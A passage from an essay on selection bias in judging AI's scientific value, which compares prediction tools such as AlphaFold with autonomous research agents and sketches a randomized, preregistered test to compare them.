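Selection bias is a weak objection to Bengio and colleagues' argument that "agentic AI may not be needed for scientific research". They base it on the design of their research cycle and use AlphaFold only as an illustration, so the argument would be no stronger or weaker without that example.

The Scientist AI proposal also addresses the worry about missing labels. The system is supposed to learn compact causal explanations of the data and then generate artificial examples from them, so that it needs less real-world data. For problems that call for broad creativity, the proposal suggests first training a general, non-agentic system and then using its output to train narrow ones (distillation). If this worked, AlphaFold and its contemporaries would be the wrong reference class for Scientist AI, because they relied on large archives of data much more than it would.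 Neither their successes nor the failures of other earlier predictors would then be strong evidence about whether the proposal will succeed.

Another reply is that some problems are worth more than others. Suppose each of the 20 favoured problems in Science 1 is worth 50 times as much as each of the other 180. The whole set is then worth 20 × 50 + 180 = 1,180 units, and the solved problems are worth 18 × 50 + 9 = 909. Prediction would have delivered 77% of the value by solving 13.5% of the problems. But if each of the other problems is worth five times as much as a favoured one, the solved problems account for only 7% of the value.

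Mahajan, who works at a company that uses AI to develop cancer treatments, gives some support to both versions. Mahajan answers Wilke's scepticism by arguing that BindCraft, which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, is transformative for targets that experimenters have already studied well. The best earlier method was to generate hundreds of thousands of random candidates and test each with AlphaFold. But Mahajan also thinks that drug companies rarely lack ideas and that the most valuable problems come later, in clinical trials, where patient data are scarce and expensive.

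About 95% of cancer drugs fail, and Mahajan's company hopes to bring that down to 70% by predicting which patients will respond. Raising the success rate from 5% to 30% would give six times as many working drugs from the same number of attempts. If Mahajan is right, one of the most valuable problems in medicine lies outside the favoured group, yet its solution could still be a predictor. But this hope is also the company's business plan, and Mahajan concedes that it isn't obvious that any of this work has produced results. Hao and colleagues found that neither a topic's earlier impact nor its funding priority had much to do with how much AI its researchers used, so their results give no reason to think that valuable problems are concentrated where the data are.

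The evidence for agents is selected in similar ways. Companies announce the problems that their agents solve, and outsiders seldom learn how many others the agents attempted. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that these systems work on problems that are easy to measure, rich in data and suited to benchmarks because people choose such problems for them. For instance, an agent might raise a battery material's conductivity without considering whether a factory could make the material, because a person chose conductivity as the goal.

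Agents may also absorb the bias of what they read. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) raises the concern that systems that search the literature, form hypotheses and write up results start from the published record, and that each stage's output becomes the next stage's input. An agent that never sees the failed experiments may well propose them again.

Lists of failed predictors are no more representative than lists of successes. Attempts to predict aftershocks and the effects of altering genes are well-known disappointments partly because researchers showed that a simple formula did as well as a deep network. Such lists also leave out problems that nobody has tried to solve by prediction, because they looked hopeless or no one thought of it.

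The date of the count also matters. Geddes criticises an essay on Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that countries eventually learn to control inflation. Hirschman's figures ended in 1961, after two unusually good years, and later figures showed no such learning. A count of AI's successes and failures in 2016 would have listed protein structure as a failure. A count of agents' achievements at the end of 2025 would have missed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Both lists are still changing quickly, so a count made today could mislead in either direction.

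### What a fair test would look like

Geddes says that to test a claim of this kind, researchers must define all the cases it should apply to and find a way to measure the features and the outcome. If there are too many cases to study, they should pick some at random. A study of AI in science could start with every project proposed to a large public funder in one year. It should include the rejected proposals, because funders also prefer work that looks feasible.

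Scientists who know nothing about the later results would then score each problem for the features that suit prediction, such as existing labels and an agreed metric. The scores could be rough. Geddes rated labour repression from human rights reports and argued that the ratings were at least as precise as the descriptions other scholars were using. If science resembled Science 1, a random sample of 200 problems would contain only about 20 favoured ones. The organisers could instead choose equal numbers of favoured and unfavoured problems and correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

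Next, the organisers would randomly assign each problem either to people with prediction-only tools or to an agent. Both groups should use the same underlying model, with the same budget and deadline, so that the only difference is who chooses the next step. The organisers would have to fix the deadline in advance and publish every result, as journals do with Registered Reports. It would also help to repeat the test every few years with newer models.

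The test would be expensive. If people with predictors solved 13.5% of their problems and agents solved 27%, the organisers would need about 135 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If agents solved only 20%, the organisers would need more than 500 in each group. At an assumed cost of $1 million per problem, even the smaller test would cost $270 million.

Open-ended research would be the hardest part to include, because nobody knows at the start what would count as success. A test with a fixed measure for every problem would therefore leave out the research that people disagree about. Instead, each team could follow its problem wherever it leads, and specialists could judge the results some years later without knowing which group produced them. Their judgements would be slow and imprecise, but the test could include problems that have no fixed measure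 of success.

Nobody seems to have run a test like this, though parts of it exist. CASP fixes its cases before anyone knows how well the predictions will do, but every case comes from a small family of problems, most of which suit prediction. First Proof gave AI systems ten unpublished problems chosen beforehand, but only in mathematics, where checking is unusually easy. Hill and Stein counted research on every protein in a large database, whether or not AlphaFold had helped with it. This is a good way to measure what a predictor changed, but their study doesn't compare the predictor with an agent.

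McGreivy wants funding agencies to pay for challenge problems in his own field, modelled on CASP. These would make failures much harder to hide. But a contest needs a clear question, hidden answers and a score, so the problems organisers could turn into contests would tend to be the ones that already suit prediction.
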